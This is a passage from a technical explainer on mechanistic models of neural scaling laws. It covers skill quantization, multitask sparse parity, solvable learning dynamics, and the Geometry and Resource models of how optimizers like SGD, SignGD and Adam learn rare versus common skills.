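- **Parameters.** If every skill costs C parameters, a network with N parameters has room for n = N/C skills. Its reducible loss falls as N^(−(α−1)), so α_N = α − 1.
- **Training steps.** The gradient from skill i is proportional to p_i, so Michaud and colleagues assume that the time to learn it is proportional to 1/p_i, or i^α. If the most common skill takes T steps, the skill at rank n takes T × n^α. After S steps the network has learned n = (S/T)^(1/α) skills, which gives α_S = (α − 1)/α.
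- **Data.** Suppose training reuses a fixed set of D examples, and a network needs at least τ examples of a skill to learn it. The last skill it can learn satisfies D × p_n = τ, so n again grows as D^(1/α), and the exponent is the same as for steps.

The original paper writes the data exponent as α + 1, so its formulas are α_N = α and α_S = α/(α + 1). An α of 0.4 in that paper corresponds to α = 1.4 here.

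Suppose α = 1.5, each skill requires 1,000 parameters, and the most common skill takes 100 steps to learn. The loss is 1 on examples of a skill the network lacks and 0 on all others.

| Skills learned | Parameters needed | Steps needed | Remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 3,162 | 0.236 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 3.2 million | 0.024 |
| 10,000 | 10 million | 100 million | 0.0077 |

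The parameter exponent is 0.5 and the step exponent is 1/3. Doubling the parameters therefore lowers the loss by 29% when parameters are the limit, while doubling the steps lowers it by 21% when steps are the limit. The gain from steps is smaller because each further skill is rarer and takes longer to learn.

The power law doesn't depend much on the assumption that the loss is the same for every missing skill. If the loss on a missing skill is instead −ln p_i, which is larger for rarer skills, the formula gains a logarithmic correction but the exponent stays the same for large n.

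Combining the formulas gives α_S = α_N/(1 + α_N), which can be tested without knowing any skill frequencies. The results are mixed. The standard Chinchilla size exponent predicts a data exponent of 0.25, reasonably close to the reported 0.285. But in the replication's fit, the data exponent is slightly larger than the size exponent, while the formula requires it to be smaller. For the Pythia language models, Michaud and colleagues measured a size exponent of 0.083, which predicts a step exponent of 0.077, but they found values between 0.037 and 0.06. These exponents are much smaller than Chinchilla's, probably because they describe the whole loss, including the part that no model can remove. Michaud and colleagues also compared exponents from many earlier studies, but considered the data too messy to support or contradict their model.

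### Multitask sparse parity

To test the mechanism directly, Michaud and colleagues needed data with a known list of skills, so they designed *multitask sparse parity*, a task on strings of zeros and ones. Each string starts with *control bits*, one per subtask, followed by *task bits*.

1. For each subtask, they choose a random set of k positions among the task bits. These sets stay fixed, and the network never sees them.
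2. For each example, they draw a subtask i with probability p_i, set control bit i to 1 and set all other control bits to 0.
3. They set each task bit to 0 or 1 at random.
4. The correct answer is the parity of the k task bits that belong to subtask i: 0 if an even number of them are 1, and 1 if an odd number are.

With three subtasks and eight task bits, one possible input is 010 10110010. The control bits, 010, select subtask 2. If that subtask's hidden positions are 1, 4 and 7, the relevant task bits are 1, 1 and 1, and the answer is their parity, 1. Flipping the fourth task bit would change the answer, but flipping the second would not.

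A network that has learned only two of the three relevant bits in a parity subtask still predicts at chance, because the third bit is equally likely to flip the answer or leave it unchanged. The task is therefore designed so that each subtask is almost all-or-nothing, and each example requires exactly one subtask. An experiment on this task can show that the proposed mechanism works in a trained network, but not that language has the same structure.

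The main experiments used 500 subtasks, 100 task bits, k = 3 and α = 1.4. At this α, the most common subtask appears about 6,000 times as often as the rarest, which appears about once in a batch of 20,000 examples. Michaud and colleagues trained networks with one hidden layer of 10 to 500 ReLU neurons for 200,000 steps, using the Adam optimizer. In separate runs they reused fixed training sets of 10,000 to 5 million examples.

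The average loss fell roughly as a power law in parameters, training steps and data. The loss on each subtask stayed level at first and then dropped quickly, at different times for different subtasks. Networks that were larger or trained on more data learned more subtasks, roughly in order of frequency. The results for network size were noisier than those for data, possibly because the random initial weights influence which subtasks a small network learns.

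The measured exponents differ from the predicted ones. At α = 1.4 the predicted step exponent is 0.29, but the measured one was 0.45. The time to learn a subtask grew as p_i^(−0.81) instead of 1/p_i, so rare subtasks took less time than expected. Using 0.81 in the derivation raises the predicted step exponent only to 0.35, which leaves more than half of the gap unexplained. The finite number of subtasks probably contributes too. As the number of learned subtasks rises from 10 to 100, the loss would fall by about 60% with an endless list of subtasks, but by about 76% with a list of 500.

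The other exponents also differed from the predictions. The size exponent was too low for small α and too high for large α. With fixed training sets, the loss fell too steeply at small α, although the number of subtasks the networks eventually learned did grow roughly as D^(1/α). The researchers attribute the discrepancy to early stopping, which ended training before the networks had learned some of the subtasks. Liu and colleagues found that changing the settings of the Adam optimizer also changed the exponents on this task.

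### Smooth loss from abrupt skills

The total loss looks smooth because each skill accounts for a small part of the remaining loss. When a network that already has n skills learns the next one, the reducible loss falls by a fraction of about (α − 1)/n. With α = 1.5, the second skill removes 22% of the remaining loss and the hundredth removes 0.5%, so only the first of these drops would be easy to see on a graph.

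*Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, 2026) measured this effect with 64 subtasks, each the parity of two bits. The total loss took 22.6 times as long to drop as the loss on the median subtask. The network tended to learn more common subtasks earlier, though not in strict order, with a rank correlation of −0.80 between frequency and time of learning.

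A network that improves gradually at everything could also produce a smooth loss curve, so the curve alone does not show that skills are discrete. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) traces the frequency mechanism to older models of debugging, assembly and repair work, in which a power law of frequencies gives the same exponent, (α − 1)/α, and equal frequencies give an exponential curve. It also shows, more generally, that three different mechanisms can produce curves of the same shape. Multitask sparse parity is useful because the experimenter can look at each subtask separately.

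### A solvable model of one skill

Michaud and colleagues assumed that learning time is proportional to 1/p_i. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues derived this relationship from the equations of gradient descent in a simpler system in *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024).

A function g_i of the whole input represents skill i. It is +1 or −1, depending on the parity of the relevant task bits, if control bit i is on, and zero if that bit is off. Only one control bit is on at a time, so the product of two different skill functions is always zero, which makes the functions orthogonal. With answers written as +1 and −1, the correct answer is the sum of the skill functions.

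The simplified system has these functions built in, and training adjusts only two numbers per skill:

f = a_1 b_1 g_1 + a_2 b_2 g_2 + … + a_N b_N g_N

The product r_i = a_i b_i is the *strength* of skill i, which is 0 if the skill is absent and 1 if it is complete. Half the mean squared error is then

L = ½ × (the sum of p_i (1 − r_i)² over the N included skills, plus the sum of p_i over the rest)

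Gradient descent changes a_i at a rate of η p_i b_i (1 − r_i) and b_i at a rate of η p_i a_i (1 − r_i), where η is the learning rate. If a_i and b_i start out equal, their product changes at the rate

dr_i/dt = 2η p_i r_i (1 − r_i)

With an initial strength of r_0, the solution after t steps is

r_i(t) = 1 / (1 + (1/r_0 − 1) e^(−2η p_i t))

This is an S-shaped curve. Growth is slow at first because the gradients for a_i and b_i are each proportional to the other parameter, and both parameters start small. It speeds up as they grow, then slows again as the error disappears. Without the product, a skill would improve fastest at the start, with no plateau. Stacked layers in a network also multiply one another's outputs, so Nam and colleagues expect them to behave similarly.

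A skill reaches half strength at t = ln(1/r_0 − 1)/(2η p_i). If all skills start at the same strength r_0, this time is proportional to 1/p_i, as the quantization model assumes. Learning looks more sudden when r_0 is smaller. Going from 10% to 90% of full strength takes 64% as long as reaching half strength when r_0 is 0.001, and 32% as long when r_0 is one millionth.

These transitions overlap in time. With α = 1.5 and r_0 = 0.001, when the skill at rank 100 is at half strength, every skill from rank 84 to rank 129 is between 10% and 90% of full strength. The network is learning 46 skills at once, which smooths the total loss further.

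Nam and colleagues prove the same exponents for time, data and size as the quantization model, and add one for computing power, defined as parameters times training time. With fixed computing power, it is best to train just long enough to learn the last skill that fits in the model. Training time then grows as N^α and computing power C as N^(α+1), where N is the number of parameters, so the loss falls as C^(−(α − 1)/(α + 1)). For α = 1.5 this exponent is −0.2, and ten times the computing power lowers the loss by 37%.

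### Predictions for trained networks

A real network has no built-in skill functions and must learn which bits matter. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues adjusted one number for each resource so that their equations matched a two-layer network trained on a single skill. They then used these numbers to predict how networks would learn five skills with α = 1.6. The last column below follows from the skill frequencies.

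| Resource | Calibration on one skill | Prediction for five skills |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | Learning is 22 times slower than with built-in functions | Skill 5 emerges 13 times later than skill 1 |
| Training data | A skill needs 800 examples | Skill 1 is complete with about 1,350 training examples in total, skill 5 with about 17,700 |
| Network size | A skill needs 4 hidden neurons | Skill 1 is complete with 4 neurons, all five with 20 |

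The predictions matched the order in which the skills rose and the approximate position of each rise. This is better evidence than fitting the five curves separately, because the calibration used none of the five-skill runs. However, five subtasks are a much easier test than the 500 that Michaud and colleagues used.

*An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* also shows where its equations fail. Trained networks took longer to finish a skill than the S-shaped curve predicts, because several neurons contribute to each skill and some learn slowly. The equations also predict that a network with too little data partly learns a skill, reaching 29% of full strength with 400 of the required 800 examples, but the networks improved more abruptly as data increased. Nam and colleagues suspect that a network treats a handful of examples of a rare skill as noise in the common ones, which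 would violate the assumption that skills do not affect each other. In the size experiment, some small networks used their neurons for a rarer skill and missed a more common one.

Nam and colleagues also trained a transformer, the architecture behind language models, on the same kind of task with α = 1.9. The time a skill took to reach 5% of full strength grew as i^α, so it was proportional to 1/p_i. The earlier finding of p_i^(−0.81) came from a different network and measured the time until a subtask's loss fell below 0.1 bits. The two results need not conflict, because that threshold marks the end of learning, whereas 5% strength marks the start.

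### Learning many components by gradient descent

In Nam and colleagues' equations, skills cannot interact because each has its own pair of parameters. Skills in an ordinary network can interact, but *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves that they can still become nearly independent during training, at least in a two-layer network.

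The network must learn a sum of many components, each depending on a single direction in the input. The i-th component has a coefficient proportional to i^(−β), with β above 1/2. All components are present in every example, but those with larger i contribute less to the answer. Ren and colleagues chose components that give a randomly oriented neuron very little gradient, so each one has a long plateau before the network learns it.

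At the start, one neuron can be drawn toward several components at once. Ren and colleagues show that these interactions stay small and that the network learns component i abruptly, at a time proportional to i^β. Once some neurons have learned a component, it disappears from the error, leaving only the other components to contribute to the gradient. Many of these sharp transitions together again produce a power law in the total loss. The network needs only slightly more neurons than the number of components it learns.

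A component's share of the loss is proportional to the square of its coefficient, or i^(−2β), so 2β corresponds to α in the quantization model. The size exponent is the same in both models, since 2β − 1 = α − 1, but the step exponent is (2β − 1)/β, or 2(α − 1)/α, which is twice the value for skills that differ in frequency. Making a skill half as common halves both its loss and its gradient. Halving a component's coefficient cuts its loss to a quarter but only halves its gradient, so minor components take less time to learn than rare skills that contribute equally to the loss. We therefore cannot infer α from a measured step exponent unless we know whether the minor skills are rare or have small coefficients.

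The proof requires the directions to be orthogonal and far fewer than the input dimensions, so it covers a network with plenty of room. Two later papers also derive sudden learning and power laws from a single mechanism. *Optimal scaling laws in learning hierarchical multi-index models* (2026) does so for two-layer networks whose target has directions of steadily declining importance, and *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) does so for a minimal model that starts from very small weights.

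Minniti and colleagues tested the exponents directly on a related parity task. Across three values of α, the size exponents were within 6% of α − 1. The data exponents differed from (α − 1)/α by 10% to 27%, and they depended on which part of the training curve the researchers fit.

### What the model leaves out

The quantization model treats skills as independent, but some skills build on others. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticizes the model for leaving these dependencies largely unexplored, and Michaud and colleagues themselves suggest that a hierarchy of skills might be more realistic.

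Minniti and colleagues showed how a dependency changes the loss curve. In one experiment with 32 subtasks, each answer combined a private parity with a parity that all the subtasks shared. The answer was 0 if both were 1, and 1 otherwise. On one subtask, the network learned the private parity first, and its loss levelled off at half a bit. That is the expected loss at this stage, because the answer is certain when the private parity is 0 and a coin toss when it is 1. The loss fell to nearly zero once the network learned the shared parity.

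Dependencies between skills can also change the order of learning. Minniti and colleagues propose that a network next learns the skill with the highest ratio of frequency to difficulty, where difficulty depends on the skills it already has. In a task with two levels of skills, networks usually learned the simpler parent skills first when the child skills were only slightly more common. When the child skills were five times as common as their parents, networks learned most of the child skills first, without building on the parents.

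The model also treats parameters and data as separate limits, so whichever is scarcer sets the number of skills. But Michaud and colleagues point out that larger networks learn more from the same data. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses their argument to motivate a formula in which the number of skills depends on both limits at once, but it interpolates smoothly between them instead of deriving how they interact.

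The researchers think their riskiest assumption is probably that a model learns everything in discrete units. Parity tasks cannot show whether this is true, because their subtasks are discrete by construction. The researchers also tried to sort a language model's behavior into discrete units.

Skills in this model never overlap. The equation for r_i contains no other skill's strength, so learning one skill cannot speed up, slow down or undo another. Overlap may matter a great deal. The network that Chen and colleagues trained without a bottleneck had the same step exponent as this model when all features were equally important, while their compressed network learned much faster.

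Without overlap, a network lacks a rare skill only if it has run out of parameters, if training stopped too soon, or if a fixed dataset contained too few examples. If the network has room for 100 skills, it never learns the 101st most frequent skill, however long training lasts, and that skill has no effect on how the other 100 develop. If enough examples were added to move the skill up to rank 100, the network would learn it instead of the skill it overtook.

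## Skills as directions in parameter space

The quantization model and the solvable equations of Nam and colleagues both keep skills apart, so learning one skill cannot disturb another. In January 2025 Liu and colleagues proposed a model in which all skills share the same parameters. They call it the *Geometry model*. It uses the skill level defined earlier, s_i = (θ − θ_0) · t_i, and adds up the losses on all skills, weighted by frequency:

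L = Σ_i p_i (1 − s_i)²

The classification version replaces (1 − s_i)² with ln(1 + e^(−s_i)), the cross-entropy loss on a yes-or-no question. A level of zero then means guessing, with a loss of 0.69, and a negative level means doing worse than guessing.

The experimenters choose the number of parameters, the number of skills and their frequencies, draw the directions t_i at random, and train θ with an ordinary optimizer. The model has no layers, neurons or text. If there are at least as many parameters as skills, the experimenters make the directions orthogonal. If there are fewer, the model is underparametrized, and the directions remain random unit vectors, which overlap.

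The frequencies usually follow the power law p_i ∝ i^(−α). A larger α makes the tail lighter. With 1,000 skills, the 900 rarest make up 31% of the data at α = 1 and only 0.5% at α = 2. Liu and colleagues mistakenly write that a larger α makes the distribution more heavy-tailed. Kunstner and Bach (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models*, correctly describe α = 2 as having the lighter tail.

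### Gradient descent on unequal skills

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the plain gradient step described earlier, with each gradient computed on a random batch. Skill j contributes −2p_j(1 − s_j)t_j to the gradient, so one step changes the parameters by

2η × Σ_j p_j (1 − s_j) t_j

The inner product of this change with t_i gives the change in skill i. If the directions are orthogonal, only skill i's own term survives, and the gap 1 − s_i shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ηp_i at every step. After t steps,

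1 − s_i = (1 − 2ηp_i)^t ≈ e^(−2ηp_i t)

The time to reach any given level is therefore proportional to 1/p_i, which matches the assumption in the quantization model. But these curves have no plateau, because every skill starts improving at the first step and improves fastest then. Rare skills also start improving immediately, but more slowly than common ones.

Raising the learning rate does not help much, because if η exceeds 1/p_1, the most common skill overshoots its target by more at every step and training diverges. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) derive the same kind of curve for classes of unequal frequency and also conclude that one step size cannot suit both common and rare classes.

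### How a common skill drowns out a rare one

Most developers train language models with Adam or one of its variants. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter, one of the gradient (m) and one of its square (v), and changes the parameter by −η × m/√v. The settings β_1 and β_2 control how much weight these averages give to past steps. If both are zero, m/√v is the gradient divided by its absolute value, which is its sign. This special case, SignGD, moves every parameter up or down by η, however small the gradient.

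Taking signs makes skills interfere even when their directions are orthogonal. Write a_i = 2p_i(1 − s_i) for the strength of skill i's gradient. With two skills, parameter k moves in the direction of

sign(a_1 t_1k + a_2 t_2k)

where t_1k and t_2k are the k-th entries of the two directions. If a_1 is much larger than a_2, the first term decides nearly every sign. With frequencies of 0.95 and 0.05, a_1 starts out 19 times as large as a_2. Out of 1,000 parameters, about 983 then move the way skill 1 needs. About 517 move the way skill 2 needs, hardly more than the 500 expected by chance.

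The entries of a random direction are approximately Gaussian with variance 1/n, where n is the number of parameters. In one step, the level of skill i then rises on average by

η √(2n/π) × a_i / √(a_1² + a_2²)

Early in training, this fraction is almost 1 for the common skill and about 0.05 for the rare one. As the common skill approaches its target, a_1 shrinks toward zero and the rare skill speeds up. When the common skill reaches 95%, the rare one is at about 15% and the two gradients are almost equally strong. From then on, the rare skill moves at close to full speed despite its low frequency, because taking the sign discards the size of its gradient.

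Liu and colleagues ran this case with 1,000 parameters, batches of 128 examples and three pairs of frequencies. They used a learning rate of 0.03 for SGD and 0.0003 for both SignGD and Adam. The table gives the number of steps each skill needs to reach 95%, calculated from the formulas above without sampling noise.

| Frequencies | SGD, common skill | SGD, rare skill | SignGD, common skill | SignGD, rare skill |
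|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 98 | 98 | 178 | 178 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 54 | 498 | 134 | 223 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 51 | 997 | 128 | 236 |

The simulations gave the same result. With SGD, the time to learn the rare skill grew roughly as 1/p_2. With SignGD, the rare skill took at most about twice as long as the common one, however unequal the frequencies. Liu and colleagues call this pattern the *domino effect*, in which one skill starts to improve quickly only when a more frequent one is nearly learned.

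The factor of two probably has a limit. With a fixed learning rate, SignGD never settles, so the level of the finished skill keeps changing by up to 0.008 per step in this example. If a second skill's frequency were far below 0.008, the finished skill would still determine most of the update signs. The researchers include these wasted updates in their simplified equations, in which skills compete for a fixed pool of updates.

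With more skills, the domino effect was clear only for the first few and only at large α, partly because rarer skills are closer to each other in frequency. At α = 4, the most common skill is 16 times as common as the second, but the ninth is only 1.5 times as common as the tenth. Neither the ninth nor the tenth can dominate the signs, so their learning curves overlap.

Adam fell between SGD and SignGD, with a delay that grew more slowly than the frequency ratio. This is likely because Adam divides its updates by the square root of an average of squared gradients, which covers roughly the last 1,000 steps at the usual setting of β_2 = 0.999. Large gradients from the common skill therefore keep the updates small well after the network has learned that skill.

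In the experiment that prompted the Geometry model, Liu and colleagues used Adam to train a two-layer network on two independent parity tasks, one ten times as frequent as the other. The rarer task took about twice as long to learn, rather than ten times as long. In the Geometry model, SignGD reproduces that delay much better than Adam does, which is awkward for the model because the original network was trained with Adam. Real networks also have their own plateaus on parity tasks, so the gradient signs may account for only part of the effect.

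### When each skill has its own parameters

The domino effect disappears if every skill depends on a different parameter. Each sign then comes from one skill only, and SignGD moves all skills at the same speed whatever their frequencies. Liu and colleagues showed this with the loss

x_1² + 0.1x_2² + 0.01x_3² + 0.001x_4²

When x_1 to x_4 were themselves the parameters, SignGD reduced all four terms at the same pace. When the x's were mixtures of all four parameters, each with a different pattern of plus and minus signs, it reduced them one after another. SGD behaved the same way in both cases.

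A language model's output head resembles the aligned case, because each token has its own row of weights. Kunstner and colleagues trained GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on Wikipedia text and sorted the tokens by frequency into groups that each made up about 10% of the data. SGD made little or no progress on the rare groups, while Adam made progress on all of them. The same gap appeared in image classifiers when the researchers made some classes much rarer than others. The gap also appeared with full-batch training, so random sampling does not explain it.

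These results match the Geometry model's prediction that SGD neglects rare skills, and they suggest that Adam learns them better than the model predicts. But predicting a rare token is a narrow skill. A skill such as arithmetic probably depends on many weights that other skills also use, which is closer to the mixed case. No experiment on GPT-2 Small has tested that directly.

Taking signs does not always speed up training either. Kunstner and Bach studied a linear model that predicts each token from the one before it. At α = 1, the number of steps needed grows almost in proportion to vocabulary size for gradient descent, but only roughly with its square root for sign descent. At common vocabulary sizes, sign descent is about 100 times faster. When α is above 1, the number of steps gradient descent needs does not depend on vocabulary size, and sign descent scales worse. The loss under gradient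 descent then falls with the step exponent (α − 1)/α, as in the quantization model.

### Too few dimensions

When there are more skills than parameters, the directions themselves overlap, and skills interfere under every optimizer. The smallest example has two parameters and three skills whose directions point 120 degrees apart. The three directions add up to zero, so the levels do too:

s_1 + s_2 + s_3 = (θ − θ_0) · (t_1 + t_2 + t_3) = 0

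No setting of the parameters can bring all three skills to 1. Suppose their frequencies are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. At the lowest loss, raising one skill slightly and lowering another by the same amount cannot reduce the loss further, so p_i(1 − s_i) must be the same for all three. The gaps 1 − s_i are therefore proportional to 1/0.6, 1/0.3 and 1/0.1. Since they must add up to 3, they are 1/3, 2/3 and 2.

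| Frequency | Final level | Loss on this skill at the start | Loss on this skill at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2/3 | 1 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | −1 | 1 | 4 |

The total loss falls from 1 to 0.6, but the rare skill ends up worse than it started. With the logistic loss, all three skills start at a 50% chance of the right answer. At the lowest loss, the chances are 85%, 69% and 8%, and the total loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.47.

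In the autoencoder of Elhage and colleagues, three features at 120 degrees to each other hardly interfered, because the ReLU removes negative interference when only one feature is active. Skills lack this protection because a network uses the same parameters on every example. A change that helps one skill remains in place when an example requires another.

Overlap can also make a skill improve and decline at different times. With overlapping directions, a step of SGD changes skill i by

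2η × Σ_j p_j (1 − s_j)(t_i · t_j)

In the triangle, each overlap is −1/2. At the start, the middle skill's own upward pull is 0.3, while the other two skills pull it down with a combined strength of (0.6 + 0.1)/2 = 0.35. Its level drops slightly, to about −0.01, then starts to rise once the common skill has been learned further and pulls less, and eventually reaches 1/3. When the overlap is positive, a common skill pulls a rare one up instead, so the rare skill can improve early.

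Liu and colleagues simulated 5, 10, 20, 40 and 100 skills in 10 dimensions, using SignGD and both kinds of loss. Two random directions there typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 or −0.3. As the number of skills grew, some skills never improved, some fell below their starting level, and many improved and then declined.

For the squared loss and many random directions, the average outcome has a simple approximate formula. At the lowest loss, the average level of a skill with frequency p_i is

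p_i / (p_i + c)

where the constant c makes all these averages add up to the number of dimensions. This works like the capacity budget for features that Scherlis and colleagues described, although here the average hides large differences. The table applies the calculation to 1,000 skills in 100 dimensions with α = 1.

| Rank of skill | Average final level | Chance of ending below zero |
|---|---|---|
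| 1 | 0.97 | Almost none |
| 10 | 0.74 | Almost none |
| 28 | 0.50 | 5% |
| 100 | 0.22 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 48% |

The outcome for the rarest skills is nearly a coin toss and depends on whether their directions happen to agree with those of the common skills. More training would not help them. All of this applies only if skills outnumber the available directions. Liu and colleagues conjecture that this is true of today's language models because they cannot fit all of their training text, but a model can fail to do so for many other reasons.

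### Loss against size and training time

To see how loss depends on size, Liu and colleagues trained models with 1,000 skills for 100,000 steps each, varying the number of dimensions and α. Below about 250 dimensions, the loss fell roughly as a power law. At α = 1, the Geometry model's size exponent was about 0.34, whereas the quantization model's formula, α − 1, gives zero. The Geometry model's exponent was also larger at the other values of α.

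The average levels in the previous calculation also give the lowest possible squared loss, which is the sum over all skills of p_i × (1 − average level of skill i). For 1,000 skills and α = 1, this loss falls as follows.

| Dimensions | Lowest loss | Exponent over the next doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 50 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| 100 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| 200 | 0.35 | |

The average exponent over this range is 0.33, close to the measured 0.34, but the curve is not a power law because it gets steeper as the number of dimensions approaches the number of skills. With 10,000 skills over the same range of dimensions, the average exponent would be 0.16.

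The loss in the simulations dropped suddenly near 600 dimensions. The researchers expected a drop at 1,000 dimensions, where the model has room for every skill, and suggested that overlap between skills might move it lower. The logistic loss offers a more specific explanation. The squared loss reaches zero only if every level is exactly 1, which takes 1,000 dimensions for 1,000 random skills. The logistic loss can get arbitrarily close to zero if every level is positive, because scaling up θ − θ_0 then makes all the answers more confident. A result from the 1960s on random points and dividing planes shows that all the levels can be positive once there are about half as many dimensions as skills, here 500. The logistic loss should therefore drop near 600 after a finite number of steps. If so, the squared-loss table above is only a rough guide to these runs.

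The step exponent was larger with SignGD than with Adam, and for large α the SignGD value was close to α − 1. In actual networks trained on multitask sparse parity, the step exponents for the best Adam settings tended to lie between (α − 1)/α and α − 1.

In other simplified models, the exponents also depend on the optimizer. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *Scaling Laws of SignSGD in Linear Regression*, analyzed a linear model that receives a random mixture of its input features. Taking the sign of the gradient effectively divides each update by the square root of the loss, so training speeds up as the loss falls. A term that falls with exponent x under SGD falls with exponent 2x/(2 − x) under sign steps, for example 0.4 instead of 1/3. But the noise from sign steps fades only if the learning rate does. *Optimizer-dependent training dynamics converge to the same one-third optimal data scaling*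 (2026) reports that two components of the loss in another toy model fell with exponents of 0.35 and 0.33 under SGD, but 0.48 and 0.08 under Adam.

### How much a matching exponent proves

Liu and colleagues point out that 0.34 is also the size exponent of the Chinchilla models. The agreement is striking for such a simple model, but it is weak evidence that language models work this way.

The exponent of 0.34 requires α = 1, which describes word frequencies, but nobody has shown that skills have the same distribution. The exponent also appears to depend on the ratio of dimensions to skills, which is unknown for a language model. If skills far outnumber dimensions, the squared-loss formula gives a much smaller exponent.

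The target is also not known precisely to two digits. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, the size exponent has a standard error of 0.02, and it describes only the loss that remains after subtracting a fitted constant of 1.82. *Ambiguous Fits* (Mlodozeniec and Frei, 2026) looked for other parameter values that fit four sets of published training runs, including the Chinchilla data, at least as well as those from the standard procedure. When these fits were extended to larger models, their estimates of the computing power needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Part of the difference arose because the standard procedure had not found the best fit. But in a synthetic example, the estimates from two fits within 1% of the best one still differed by a factor of 75.

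The exponents also vary with the data. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) computes the ratio of the data exponent to the size exponent from published estimates. For text datasets alone, the ratio ranges from 0.82 to 2.70. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* finds it more accurate to let the data exponent change with model size, which the standard formula does not allow.

Liu and Gore, who both worked on the Geometry model, later proposed a rival explanation that doesn't involve skills competing in parameter space. They derived a size exponent of 1/3 from their width and depth terms, so observing an exponent near 1/3 cannot decide between the two accounts. Changing α in the training data would be a better test, because the Geometry model predicts that the size exponent will change, while Liu and Gore predict that it will mostly stay the same.

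### Comparing optimizers

The Geometry model takes seconds to run, so Liu and colleagues also used it to study newer optimizers. They compared Adam with AdEMAMix and Lion on 10 or 40 skills in 10 dimensions, with α = 2, the logistic loss and three levels of gradient noise.

AdEMAMix adds a second, much slower average of the gradient to Adam. The fast average covers about 10 steps and the slow one about 10,000, long enough to collect the signal from a skill that rarely appears. In the toy model, AdEMAMix learned faster than Adam when the gradients were noisy, especially with 40 skills. With little noise, it was sometimes slower, or overshot and oscillated, because the slow average kept pushing in an outdated direction. AdEMAMix also widened the differences between skills, reaching higher levels than Adam on the skills Adam had learned well and lower levels on the others.

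Lion moves each parameter by the sign of an averaged gradient. It was the fastest at first in nearly every case, then fluctuated widely. It tended to learn a skill either completely or not at all. Which skills it failed to learn was partly random, so it missed some frequent skills while learning rarer ones.

A large benchmark partly supports these findings. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tuned 11 optimizers on language models with 124 to 720 million parameters. As expected from the toy model, Lion did poorly with small batches, whose gradients are noisy, and improved greatly with larger ones. AdEMAMix gave the lowest loss in long runs with both small and large batches, whereas the toy model had suggested that it would lose its advantage when noise is low. The two noise scales are not directly comparable, so even the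 larger batches may have been noisy by the toy model's standards.

*SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that SOAP and Muon, two optimizers that treat each weight matrix as a whole, consistently beat a standard version of Adam on models with several billion parameters. The Geometry model's parameters form a plain list with no matrices, so it cannot represent what distinguishes Muon.

### Convexity and overfitting

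The loss in the Geometry model is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum. All optimizers that converge reach the same lowest loss and differ only in how fast they approach it. Liu and colleagues list convexity as a limitation because the loss of a real network is not convex. A network with several layers can end up in different places depending on its starting weights and optimizer. It can also change the directions of its skills during training, whereas the triangle's directions are fixed, so the network might find a better arrangement for the rare skill than a level of −1.

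The model also does not describe overfitting, because it has no separate test data. The researchers tried SignGD on addition modulo 59, a task where generalization matters. Without weight decay, a small network trained with SignGD reached about 90% accuracy on new examples, compared with almost zero with Adam. Their work on the toy model led them to try SignGD, but the model cannot explain this result, because its skill levels don't distinguish between learning a rule and memorizing examples. This limitation matters most for rare skills, which are the easiest to memorize because they have the fewest examples.

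## Skills competing for training updates

The Geometry model tracks every parameter to describe a few skill levels. In the same 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues replaced it with a smaller model that tracks only the levels. In their SignGD runs, as the model learned the common skill, fewer parameters moved in the direction that improved it, and more moved in the direction that improved the rare skill. This suggested treating updates as a limited supply divided among the skills.

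### The Resource model

Let u_i = 1 − s_i be the part of skill i that the network has yet to learn, which falls from 1 to 0 during training. The strength of the skill's gradient is p_i u_i. In the *Resource model*, a skill improves in proportion to its share of the total gradient strength:

du_i/dt = −η p_i u_i / (Σ_j p_j u_j + N_0)

Here η is an overall speed, proportional to the learning rate and to the square root of the number of parameters. N_0 stands for updates that help no skill. If N_0 is zero, the shares add up to one, and the skill levels rise by a total of η per unit of time.

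If a common skill has a frequency of 0.9 and a rare skill has a frequency of 0.1, the common skill gets 90% of the updates at first. When the common skill reaches a level of 90%, the rare skill is at 23%, and the gradient strength is 0.090 for the common skill and 0.077 for the rare one. Soon after, the rare skill gets most of the updates.

The Resource model's sharing rule is a simplification that overstates the competition between skills of similar frequency. Under SignGD in the Geometry model, skill i moves at a speed proportional to p_i u_i divided by the square root of the sum of squared strengths, so two equally strong skills each move at 71% of full speed. Under the sharing rule, each moves at only 50%.

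For skills with overlapping directions, Liu and colleagues replace p_i u_i in the numerator with a sum over all skills of each skill's gradient strength times its overlap with skill i. This version also reproduces the curves that rise and then fall.

### Wasted updates

Under SignGD, a skill the network has already learned keeps oscillating around its target and still determines the signs of some gradient components. Random noise in a batch determines the signs of others. N_0 combines both effects in one number, which Liu and colleagues chose by matching the Resource model's curves to the Geometry model's.

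In the experiments, lowering the learning rate reduced N_0, because finished skills then bounce less. Adding gradient noise or using smaller batches raised it, and the Adam optimizer's settings can also change it. But the same N_0 still worked with α raised from 2 to 4, with 100 skills instead of 10, or with exponentially falling frequencies instead of a power law. This supports the model, which would explain little if N_0 had to be refitted for every dataset.

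When the remaining gradients are much smaller than N_0, the denominator hardly changes, and each skill improves at a rate of about ηp_i u_i/N_0. Each skill then follows the same kind of learning curve as under SGD, with a learning time proportional to 1/p_i. A large N_0 therefore removes the advantage that sign steps give to rare skills.

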